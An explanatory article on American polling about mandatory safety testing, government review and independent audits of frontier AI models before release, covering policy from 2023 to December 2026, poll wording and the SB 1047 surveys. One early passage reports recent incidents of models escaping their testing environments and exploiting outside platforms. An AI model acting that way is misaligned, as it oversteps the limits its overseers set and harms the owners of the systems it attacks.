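# Public polling on mandatory safety testing and independent audits of AI models before release

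## What do polls on AI safety testing ask about?

Polls on AI safety testing measure whether people want the most powerful AI systems to be checked for dangers, by their developers or by others, before the public can use them. Most of this polling is American. Many of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, and as of early December 2026 no federal law there requires such checks. Majorities have favoured testing in nearly every survey since 2023, but support ranged from about 59% to 89% in polls from mid-2026 alone. Some of that variation arises because pollsters described different things. "Testing", "review", "vetting" and "audit" can each refer to several arrangements, which differ in who does the checking, whether the developer may refuse, and what happens when a model performs badly.

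Specialists call the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time "frontier models." Pollsters usually say "most advanced" or "most powerful" AI. Pre-deployment testing means checking such a model for dangerous abilities or failures before its public release.

### What testers look for

The federal testing office, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), focuses on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Typically, an evaluator gives the model a task that an attacker might give it, such as finding a security hole in software, and scores how far it gets. Models sold to the public refuse many of these requests. Developers therefore often give testers versions with weaker safeguards or none, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding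 Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

Evaluators also test for loss of control, in which a model acts outside its instructions, for instance by attacking computers that nobody told it to attack. This concern was largely theoretical when polling on the subject began, but by November 2026 *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

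Many people also have harm to children in mind. In a May 2026 poll, the Institute for Family Studies offered respondents 11 kinds of harm for which the government might evaluate AI, including damage to mental health and scams. Its report on the poll, *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, argues that experts think mostly of national security while voters take a wider view. When a poll question mentions "safety" without saying what kind, a respondent may be picturing a chatbot talking with a teenager, which is not among the risks that NIST names.

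### Four arrangements that polls blur

Required self-testing is the lightest of the four. The law requires a developer to safety-test its own model, and perhaps to report the results. Developers already do much of this by choice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they run their own evaluations and publish safety assessments, which can leave a company as the main judge of its own product.

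Under government testing, officials or their experts get access to the model and examine it themselves. This can be voluntary or compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants it to be compulsory. He doubts that private testers could replace the government because he thinks they lack the capacity and the security clearances (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

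A private third-party auditor is neither the developer nor part of the government. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argued for this kind of audit in remarks that thezvi quotes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. She said the federal government cannot verify every model and should not try, so it should accredit private organisations to work inside the laboratories and call in regulators when a company falls short. An auditor may examine a particular model or only the developer's safety practices, so a company could pass an audit without any outsider having tested its newest model.

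Approval before release concerns who can stop a launch, which is a separate question from who does the testing. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, invoked this kind of approval in spring 2026 when he said that AI models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Manufacturers run most drug trials, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the results justify a sale, so approval can be combined with self-testing. Government testing can also exist without any power of approval, as it does for cars. Federal researchers crash cars, share the data and set standards, as the Associated Press describes in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). But American carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need a permit to sell each new model. A pollster who compares AI with "other products that could affect public safety" therefore leaves respondents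 to decide whether to think of cars or drugs.

That phrase comes from a survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates AI safety policy. The survey is useful here because it asked the same 1,007 likely voters about several arrangements on 10 and 11 June 2026. The table sorts five questions from AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) by what respondents learned from the wording.

| What AIPI asked about | Who checks the model | Must the developer take part? | Can a bad result stop the release? |
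|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts testing models for national security risks | Federal government | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Required review" against "voluntary review" | Federal government | This is the choice on offer | Not stated |
| A formal review before wide release, with new drugs as the comparison | Federal government | Yes | Implied |
| Government-led against company-led safety standards | Government or the company itself | Not stated | Not stated |
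| A bill obliging companies to run safety tests before release | The developer | Yes | Not stated |

People who support the bill in the last row endorse self-testing, but not necessarily letting officials see the model. None of the survey's 35 questions mentioned a private auditor. Other sponsors also blur the terms in their reports. The Institute for Family Studies calls the same White House proposal vetting, pre-deployment testing and "mandatory safety evaluations", though the first two could be voluntary.

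### Policy from 2023 to December 2026

US policy on AI safety testing kept changing while pollsters were writing their questions. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report their training and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order did not give officials the power to block a model's release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

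The testing office that grew out of the same order survived. It was founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with it in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did the same on 5 May 2026. By then, the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

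For a few weeks in spring 2026, the White House considered making government vetting of AI models compulsory. In April, Anthropic had limited the release of a model, Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and federal officials were alarmed. An early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have required vetting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump called off a signing in May. Prairie Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) that he did so because he worried the order would make American companies lose their lead over China.

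On 2 June, Trump signed a softer version of the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners; an earlier draft had allowed up to 90. The order covers only models that reach a classified threshold of cyber capability, and one clause bars reading it as authority for compulsory licensing or "preclearance". Officials completed the detailed framework in August but, as CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), did not publish it. Eight days after Trump signed the order, AIPI was still asking voters about an executive order that officials were "considering".

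Congress and the states have leaned more towards audits. In early June a bipartisan group in the House released the Great American AI Act, which would require audits of frontier developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The combination drew immediate opposition (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California enacted two laws in September 2026: SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both deal mainly with who may audit and how. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would add a requirement the two laws lack, that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development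 and deployment.

The main federal step of the autumn was again voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). The companies promised controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. They did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. At a meeting on 3 December, they promised to hire their auditors by the end of the month and aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Advocates of compulsory audits remain unsatisfied, and some of them warn about the risk of leaving the matter to the companies in the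 Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

CAISI has had a poor year, losing two directors within months. Its budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In November the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST now lists it under yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but pollsters in mid-2026 used the older name in their questions.

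Congress is also considering proposals to require approval before release. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 10 November, Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations to release the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Any such bill will be decided by the Congress that begins in January 2027, in which Democrats will hold both chambers, but the president has so far preferred voluntary measures.

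### How to read the numbers

The toplines are the first document to look for, because they give each question's exact wording and overall results. Press releases often reduce a long question to a phrase like "support testing", which omits the distinctions in the table above.

Poll results can also depend on whom the pollster interviewed. In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster dials random telephone numbers or writes to random addresses. An opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, is cheaper and faster, but its members may differ from other people in ways no one has measured. Some pollsters report on all adults, others on registered voters or likely voters. Each firm has its own definition of likely voters, who tend to be older and more interested in politics.

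Pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample resembles the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting can change a sample's makeup considerably. In AIPI's June survey, 823 people, or 82% of the sample, answered a question asked only of those who had voted in 2024, but voters make up 95% of the weighted results.

The margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the true figure because of chance in sampling. For a share near 50%, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of respondents. For AIPI's 1,007 respondents, this gives 3.1 percentage points, meaning that about 95 in 100 random samples of that size would land within 3.1 points of the true figure. AIPI states a margin of 4.2 points, probably because of weighting. Counting people unequally makes a sample behave like a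 smaller one, in this case a simple random sample of about 544. For the 305 respondents who identified with neither party, even the simple formula gives 5.6 points, so small differences between party groups could easily be due to chance. The formula also assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel is not, and leaves out the effect of question wording, which can easily be larger than 4 points.

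Question format also affects the results. A forced choice makes respondents pick between two stated positions, such as voluntary and required review in AIPI's poll (which also allowed "not sure"). Other questions present one policy and ask whether respondents support or oppose it, sometimes after an argument from each side. A forced choice shows which of two options people prefer, but not whether they would have thought of either unprompted or preferred a third.

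### Who does the asking

A pollster conducts the survey, while a sponsor pays for it and usually has a say in the questions. Sometimes one organisation does both. Gallup, the oldest firm covered here, runs a panel whose members it recruits at random. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut has long polled by telephone, with interviewers calling random numbers. YouGov, which began in Britain, surveys members of its opt-in panel for news organisations and paying clients. Verasight, a younger American firm, polls online and recruits through both random contact and advertising.

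AIPI has polled on AI policy more persistently than most organisations, which makes its repeated questions valuable. It also wants stricter rules and chooses the wording. The Institute for Family Studies, which hired YouGov for its May poll, campaigns on technology and children and had already criticised the White House for trying to block state AI laws. Advocacy does not make a result false, and both organisations disclose enough for readers to see their aims. But a sponsor decides which arguments respondents hear first. In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed, each had a poll to cite.

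## How many Americans support mandatory testing before release?

Between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of Americans favour legally requiring a safety check on powerful AI before its release. Support varies with the kind of check, so the table below lists each result with the arrangement respondents were asked about.

The closest questions come from six organisations. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents arguments from both sides before asking for their view in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults for Demand Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). Two polls date from the same week of May 2026, when the White House was considering mandatory vetting. YouGov ran the one reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1,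 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*. Morning Consult ran the other, *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which covers only Republican voters, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. AIPI's survey followed in June, as did Verasight's self-funded survey, reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

| Sponsor | Dates | Sample | What the pollster proposed | For | Against | Unsure |
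|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | 30 July–7 Aug 2025 | 1,202 adults | Tests by the government or a verified third party, which AI that makes important decisions about people must pass | 79% | 20% | 0% |
| Demand Progress | 6–11 Sept 2025 | 2,000 adults | Companies must prove their systems safe before release | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies | 7 May 2026 | Voters among 1,000 Americans | The White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% | 4% | 14% (neutral) |
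| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 8–10 May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Independent security testing required by law | 71% | 17% voluntary self-testing, 12% no testing standards | None reported |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Same poll | Same sample | Required third-party audits of advanced AI companies | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| AIPI | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
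| AIPI | Same poll | Same sample | Required government review, with voluntary review as the alternative | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| AIPI | Same poll | Same sample | Government testing for national security risks, with no mention of compulsion | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Required independent review before deployment | 89% | 11% | None reported |
| Verasight | Same poll | Same sample | Federal power to block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% | About 20% | None reported |

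### From self-testing to the power to block a release

The bill in AIPI's survey sets the lightest requirement in the table. AIPI told respondents that companies building the most powerful systems would have to test them before release, partly to ensure that bad actors could not turn them into weapons. It also told them that opponents expected the bill to slow innovation and give the government too much control. The 71% who supported the bill endorsed mandatory self-testing, which might change little for a developer that already tests its models and publishes the results.

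Only 59% of the same people supported letting government experts test models for national security risks. But 62% preferred government-led to company-led standards when AIPI made them choose, and the two testing questions differ in several ways, so the lower support may not reflect a preference for testing by companies.

Demand Progress asked in a single sentence, without arguments for or against, whether companies should have to prove an AI system safe before the public could use it. Among the 1,700 registered voters in the sample, 79% said yes, three points more than among all adults. The wording leaves open who would judge the proof and which systems would need it. Taken literally, it also requires proof that no test can provide, since testers cannot show that they have found every danger. In the published questionnaire, the question follows one about whether AI could be used in dangerous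 ways, which mentions nuclear and biological weapons and blackmail. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just been thinking about such dangers when they answered.

The most useful result on whether testing should be mandatory comes from AIPI, which asked people to choose between required and voluntary government review. The options differed only in whether the company could refuse. Required review was the choice of 65%, while 22% preferred voluntary review, which is still a form of testing. In a separate question, 64% supported writing CAISI, the federal testing office, into law so that a future administration could not simply abolish it. This would not require developers to work with the office.

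Support is highest in the table for independent checks. Verasight found that 89% of adults favoured requiring third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, 53% of them strongly. It also found that 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. Morning Consult found that 85% of Republican voters supported required third-party audits.

The same Republicans were less united when offered alternatives. Asked which approach they preferred, 71% chose independent testing required by law, 17% wanted companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. Two questions later, 50% chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither". The 91% who chose one of the two compulsory arrangements must include at least two-thirds of those who had rejected mandatory testing. The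 71% is therefore a better guide than the 85% or the 91% to how many Republican voters prefer a mandate to a less strict approach.

Support for stopping a release is about as high as support for testing. In Verasight's survey, 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. In the poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 81% would let it delay a release if national security experts determined that the system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Both questions are about systems already found to be dangerous, so it is easier to say yes to them than to a rule that keeps every new model off the market until it passes testing.

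The Maryland researchers did ask about mandatory testing before release, but for programs that decide such things as who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. The answers are therefore little evidence of opinion on chatbots or frontier models as such. The tests would check for legal violations, weak security and bias, and a program that failed would not be approved for general use.

In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% said the same of each opposing argument. The most convincing of the opposing arguments was that federal bureaucrats would build their own biases into the tests. Afterwards, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, so it is hard to argue that people support testing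 only because they haven't heard the drawbacks. Some of the support was lukewarm, however. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal 6 or higher, so at least 9 of the 79 points came from people who rated it no better than tolerable or gave no rating. The survey also found that 78% would let the government audit such programs once they are in use and require companies to fix any problems.

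The polls' results differ partly because they handle people without an opinion differently. Verasight reported four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, and no "not sure". On another question in the same survey, about the industry's own proposals, a third of respondents said they were unsure or lacked the information to judge. Some of the 89% who supported third-party review would probably have said the same if given the option. A rough correction is to count only people who took a side. This raises support to 85% for AIPI's bill and 86% for Demand Progress's "prove safe" question, close to Verasight's 89%, but only to 72% for AIPI's question about national security testing. The correction assumes that undecided people would split as the others did, but nobody knows whether they would.

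The same caution applies to the "20 to 1" in the title of the Institute for Family Studies report. The ratio is 82% divided by 4%, and because the 4% is rounded, the true ratio in the sample could be between about 18 to 1 and 23 to 1. It also leaves out the 14% who were neutral.

Later polls have asked about testing less directly. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac found that a large majority supported making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), but such a requirement does not settle who runs the tests. In Massachusetts, three-quarters of voters favoured proposed regulations that would create a commission on AI, as GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported. The commission would consider, among other things, whether developers should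 hire third-party auditors, so the poll shows support for studying an audit requirement rather than imposing one.

### Party

Democrats and Republicans differ less over testing than over AI regulation in general. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-sample survey of 1,320 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, shows the gap on regulation in general. It had no question on testing, but it asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The last row of the table below gives the share who answered "too little".

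| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI: bill requiring companies to run safety tests | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| AIPI: required government review, over voluntary | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| AIPI: government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| Program for Public Consultation: tests for AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 84% | 63% |
| Institute for Family Studies: the White House's vetting proposal | 79% (Harris voters) | 90% (Trump voters) | Not reported |
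| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 61% |

Neither party consistently supports testing more than the other. Support is 9 points higher among Republicans when AIPI asks about national security, and 8 points higher among Democrats when it asks whether review should be mandatory. AIPI's sample had about 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans. With groups that size, chance alone could produce a gap of around 7 points, or nearly 10 after allowing for weighting, so neither difference is firmly established.

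The AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), goes further and calls partisan differences "negligible". Its chart of party gaps omits required review, which has one of the larger gaps. According to another chart's heading, every oversight measure tested clears 65% among Republicans, but the toplines give 62% for required review and 61% for government-led standards. Both are still clear majorities. Republican support for required review is notable because Trump had just signed his order making review voluntary, though the question did not mention him or the order.

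Republican support can rise when a question mentions the president's side. The Institute for Family Studies described vetting as the White House's proposal, and 90% of Trump voters supported it, with 3% opposed. Its researchers had expected Harris voters to hold back because of the association with Trump, and to some extent they did, but only 5% opposed the plan. The two groups differed mainly in the share who stayed neutral, about 16% of Harris voters and 7% of Trump voters. Their support was equal on later questions about testing for national security and for family well-being, which did not mention the White House. The label may explain the earlier gap, but the questions also covered different subjects, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that shows the label to only half the sample.

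Morning Consult's poll, which began the day after YouGov's, suggests that 90% may be on the high side. It described a plan Trump was considering to "allow the federal government to test" advanced systems for national security risks. Among Republican voters, 47% supported this strongly and 30% somewhat. Republican identifiers and Trump voters are overlapping but different groups, and this time "not sure" was an option, which 11% chose. Rocco's press release for the sponsor, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, was written while the executive order was still under discussion and presented the results as agreement with Trump's own statements. Three of the four questions before the one on mandatory testing had quoted or named the president or his officials.

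In the Maryland survey, support among independents was 18 points lower than among Democrats and 21 points lower than among Republicans. Independents were also more likely to have read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI (46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats). In AIPI's survey, their support for the bill was close to everyone else's, but 22% were unsure. The weaker support among independents may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the subject more than opposition to testing.

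Answers to broader questions seem to divide more along party lines. In Annenberg's survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points on whether the government had done too little. A poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Even so, few Republicans want less regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said the government had done too much. Another 31% of Republicans thought the amount was about right, but they could still support a particular safety test.

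### Age and other differences

In AIPI's survey, young adults were the main exception to the large majorities. Only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of the whole sample. Each age group had roughly 200 to 400 respondents. A group of 200 would have a margin of error of about 7 points, or 9 with weighting, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point difference.

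Other polls do not show young people turning against testing. In the Maryland survey, 84% of those aged 18 to 34 favoured compulsory tests, more than in any other age group. Support was lowest, at 69%, among people aged 55 to 64. The Institute for Family Studies found large majorities in favour in every generation it reported, but it left out the oldest because its sample included only 26 registered voters born before 1946. Verasight did find that strong support for making companies publish their test results was less common among adults under 30 (47%) than among those aged 65 and over (63%).

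One possible explanation is that young people want testing but object to the federal government doing it under Trump. AIPI's question specified government review, while the Maryland proposal allowed an independent tester. But Democrats chose required review more often than Republicans did, even though 86% of Democrats in AIPI's survey strongly disapproved of Trump, which counts against this explanation.

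The 50% figure may partly reflect the young people in AIPI's opt-in panel rather than young Americans in general. Young voters in that panel were the least worried about AI, with 41% more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll found the reverse, with people under 30 more concerned than those over 60. Annenberg's results also point that way, with 47% of adults under 30 expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 74% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

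Worry about AI does not reliably predict support for testing. In AIPI's survey, 65% of women were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of men. Yet men were somewhat more likely than women to favour compulsory tests in the Maryland survey, by 83% to 76%. Support there varied more by education, from 75% among people with no more than a high school education to 93% among those with a postgraduate degree.

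### Which harms people want tested

Most voters want evaluators to look for more than threats to national security. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 88% wanted AI systems evaluated for national security and 87% for their effect on the well-being of children and families. Majorities also supported evaluation for each of the 11 specific harms the poll listed, which YouGov showed in random order.

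The institute's researchers think the result on children may be the more spontaneous of the two, because experts talk about it less and the public has had fewer cues. That is plausible, but respondents were reacting to a list they didn't write. They did not have to rank the harms or give anything up to approve another evaluation, so the near-tie between 88% and 87% doesn't show which danger people would put first if testers had limited time.

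A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center is better evidence that the worry about children is widespread, because its sponsor was not testing a campaign theme. Asked what effect AI would have on children's safety online over the next ten years, 61% of respondents expected a negative one and 11% a positive one. Of the 13 areas in the survey, only personal privacy and data security drew more pessimism, at 69%. Majorities of both parties were pessimistic about children's safety, including 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

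In Morning Consult's poll, 83% of Republican voters were very or somewhat concerned that terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI to harm Americans. But the argument that the largest share of the Maryland respondents (47%) found "very convincing" was about a more ordinary failure, in which a program for detecting unemployment insurance fraud wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their homes.

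Pre-release tests could reveal only some of the problems that people want the government to guard against. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the country's workers. Evaluators can check whether a model acts against its instructions, but job losses depend on what employers do with the model after its release.

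## How much do wording and sponsorship change the result?

In June 2026, two polls taken eight days apart measured support for checking powerful AI before release. AIPI asked likely voters about tests by government experts and found 59% support, while Verasight asked adults about a requirement for independent review and found 89%. Opinion rarely moves 30 points in a week, and the stated margins of error (4.2 points for AIPI and 2.8 for Verasight) cover only a small part of the gap. Most of it must come from differences in what the pollsters proposed, which answers they allowed and whom they reached.

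### Eight questions for the same voters

The AI Policy Institute acknowledges in its web summary of the June survey that the size of the majority "depends on the question". It asked the same 1,007 people eight questions about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. In three of the eight, it presented an argument from each side and then asked whether respondents supported a single proposal.

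| Support | Key phrase in the question | Who tests | Compulsory? | Objection shown to respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | "let government experts test the most advanced AI models before release" | Government experts | Not stated | "Too much influence over private technology companies"; slower American AI development |
| 65% | "a more formal safety review process" | Not stated | Not stated | "Red tape"; slower innovation; officials controlling which products reach the public |
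| 71% | "require companies building the most powerful AI systems to conduct safety tests" | The companies | Yes | Slower innovation; too much government control over AI development |

The same people answered all three questions, so at least 12% of them supported the bill in the last row but not the government tests in the first. The gap was widest among Democrats, with 56% supporting the government tests and 72% supporting the bill. Among Republicans it was only 7 points. In the same survey, 70% of Democrats chose required government review over voluntary review, so distrust of the Trump administration does not easily explain the pattern.

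The objections don't neatly explain the results either. "Red tape", the most obviously negative phrase, appeared in the question that drew 65% and not in the one that drew 59%. AIPI changed who would do the testing, its legal force, the arguments and the question's place in the questionnaire at once, so the figures cannot show how much each change mattered.

Separating them would take a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster randomly gives half the respondents one version of a question and the other half a version with a single difference. The AI Policy Institute says in its report that it used such experiments for several subjects. But the toplines show no split for these eight questions, and the web summary gives all 1,007 respondents as the base for each.

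In the other five questions, respondents chose between two policies:

- 62% preferred government-led to company-led standards.
- 65% preferred required to voluntary review.
- 68% preferred a formal review to "light-touch oversight".
- 69% preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on AI opportunity.
- 78% preferred "regulatory guardrails" to "no regulation".

The 78% figure is partly due to a weak alternative. The "no regulation" option would have placed all responsibility for illegal activity on the people using AI, and only 8% chose it.

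AIPI's questions about a ban show most clearly how much a rival option can change a result. The ban would have made it illegal, for the time being, to build AI systems more powerful than today's. Voters preferred it by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation, but rejected it by 66% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails. The description of the ban barely changed between the two questions, and a campaigner could truthfully report either result. The share choosing a proposed ban on new local data centres fell in the same way, from 57% to 38%.

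### What happens to people who are unsure

Unlike AIPI, Verasight reported no "not sure" answers. Counting only people who took a side raises support in AIPI's polling to 85% for the bill (71 ÷ 84) and 72% for tests by government experts (59 ÷ 82). By this calculation, the missing "not sure" option accounts for 13 of the 30 points between AIPI's 59% and Verasight's 89%.

But undecided people may not split like everyone else when they have to choose, as a YouGov poll from September 2024 suggests. The poll's sponsor also co-sponsored SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill, and the results appear in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). YouGov first asked 1,136 registered voters nationwide about the bill, and 78% supported it, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. If the unsure had split like everyone else, total support would have been 87%. YouGov then asked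 whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without a "not sure" option, and 80% said he should sign. If everyone who had taken a side stuck to it, about eight in ten of the undecided chose rejection.

The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) asked Californians whether they supported the bill and whether Newsom should sign it, with "not sure" as an option on both questions. Among those who took a side, 75% supported the bill and 79% wanted him to sign it. The questions differ slightly, since someone could like a bill and still not want the governor to sign it, but the results showed no sign of such reluctance.

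If AIPI's undecided voters in June 2026 had also split two to eight, support would have risen only to 74% for the bill and 63% for the government tests. One poll is weak evidence for that split, but it suggests that the missing option could explain as little as 4 of the 30 points.

But when Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

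### The SB 1047 polls

Pollsters disagreed most sharply over SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed the following month. According to The American Prospect, the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model then known. It would have required them to write safety plans. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety if the developer had ignored its plan or if the plan fell short of industry best practice.

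Supporters of the bill polled first. In May 2024, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). AIPI ran its own polls in July and August. Just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), a poll by Adam Rosenblatt of the firm Bold Decision that reported more opposition than support.

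After criticism of its earlier polling, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The table lists the descriptions in order of date.

| Pollster and dates (2024) | Sample | How respondents learned about the bill | Arguments included | For | Against | Unsure or neutral |
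|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | 800 likely voters in California | Companies must test the most powerful systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophic harm | None against | 77% | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Companies must run safety tests and are liable for catastrophes if they failed to take precautions | Both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% |
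| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters in California | A new state agency decides how companies may develop AI, and small startups risk fines of tens of millions of dollars | Against only | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same description as in May | None against | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters in California | Developers must adopt safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance; a new state board regulates them | Both sides | 62% | 25% | About 13% |

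Two polls of likely California voters, taken within three months of each other, put support for the bill at 77% and 28%. The lower figure came from a question that gave no argument for the bill and did not mention safety testing, its central purpose. The pollster told respondents that startups might have to pay if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave California, taking jobs with them.

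State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told The American Prospect that this was the most manipulative "push poll" question he had ever seen and that it described "a made-up bill". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called the question badly biased and was surprised that only 46% opposed the bill after hearing it. The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill and pointed to the bill's text on financial penalties. It had first given the results to Politico's California newsletter, and the full questionnaire appeared later the same day.

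The Chamber's defence fails on the startups, because most people who read "small startup companies" don't imagine a company that could spend more than $100 million on training one model. But Wiener's complaint about the state agency goes too far. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version of the bill did establish a state entity to oversee the development of these models. AIPI and Ball still described a state board in September.

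The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) did not mention the new state body in its main July question. When it asked about eight provisions separately, the state body was the least popular, with 53% in favour and 34% unsure, while 67% supported testing large models for catastrophic capabilities. The Chamber therefore described the bill in its question by the least popular provision, while AIPI described it by more popular ones.

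Even so, AIPI's questions included arguments against the bill. In July, AIPI told respondents that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering" and expected the law to create needless red tape. The strategist who criticised the Chamber thought AIPI's question much fairer, but acknowledged that its choice of arguments was debatable. The poll with Ball found 62% in favour, which is within the range of results AIPI had reported on its own, including 65% and 70% in its two August polls.

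Republicans seem to have been the most sensitive to wording. Their support for the bill was 73% in the May poll, which included no opposing argument, and 44% in AIPI's July poll, which included several. Democratic support was 82% in May and 71% in July. The polls used different methods and descriptions, so the opposing arguments may account for only part of the drop.

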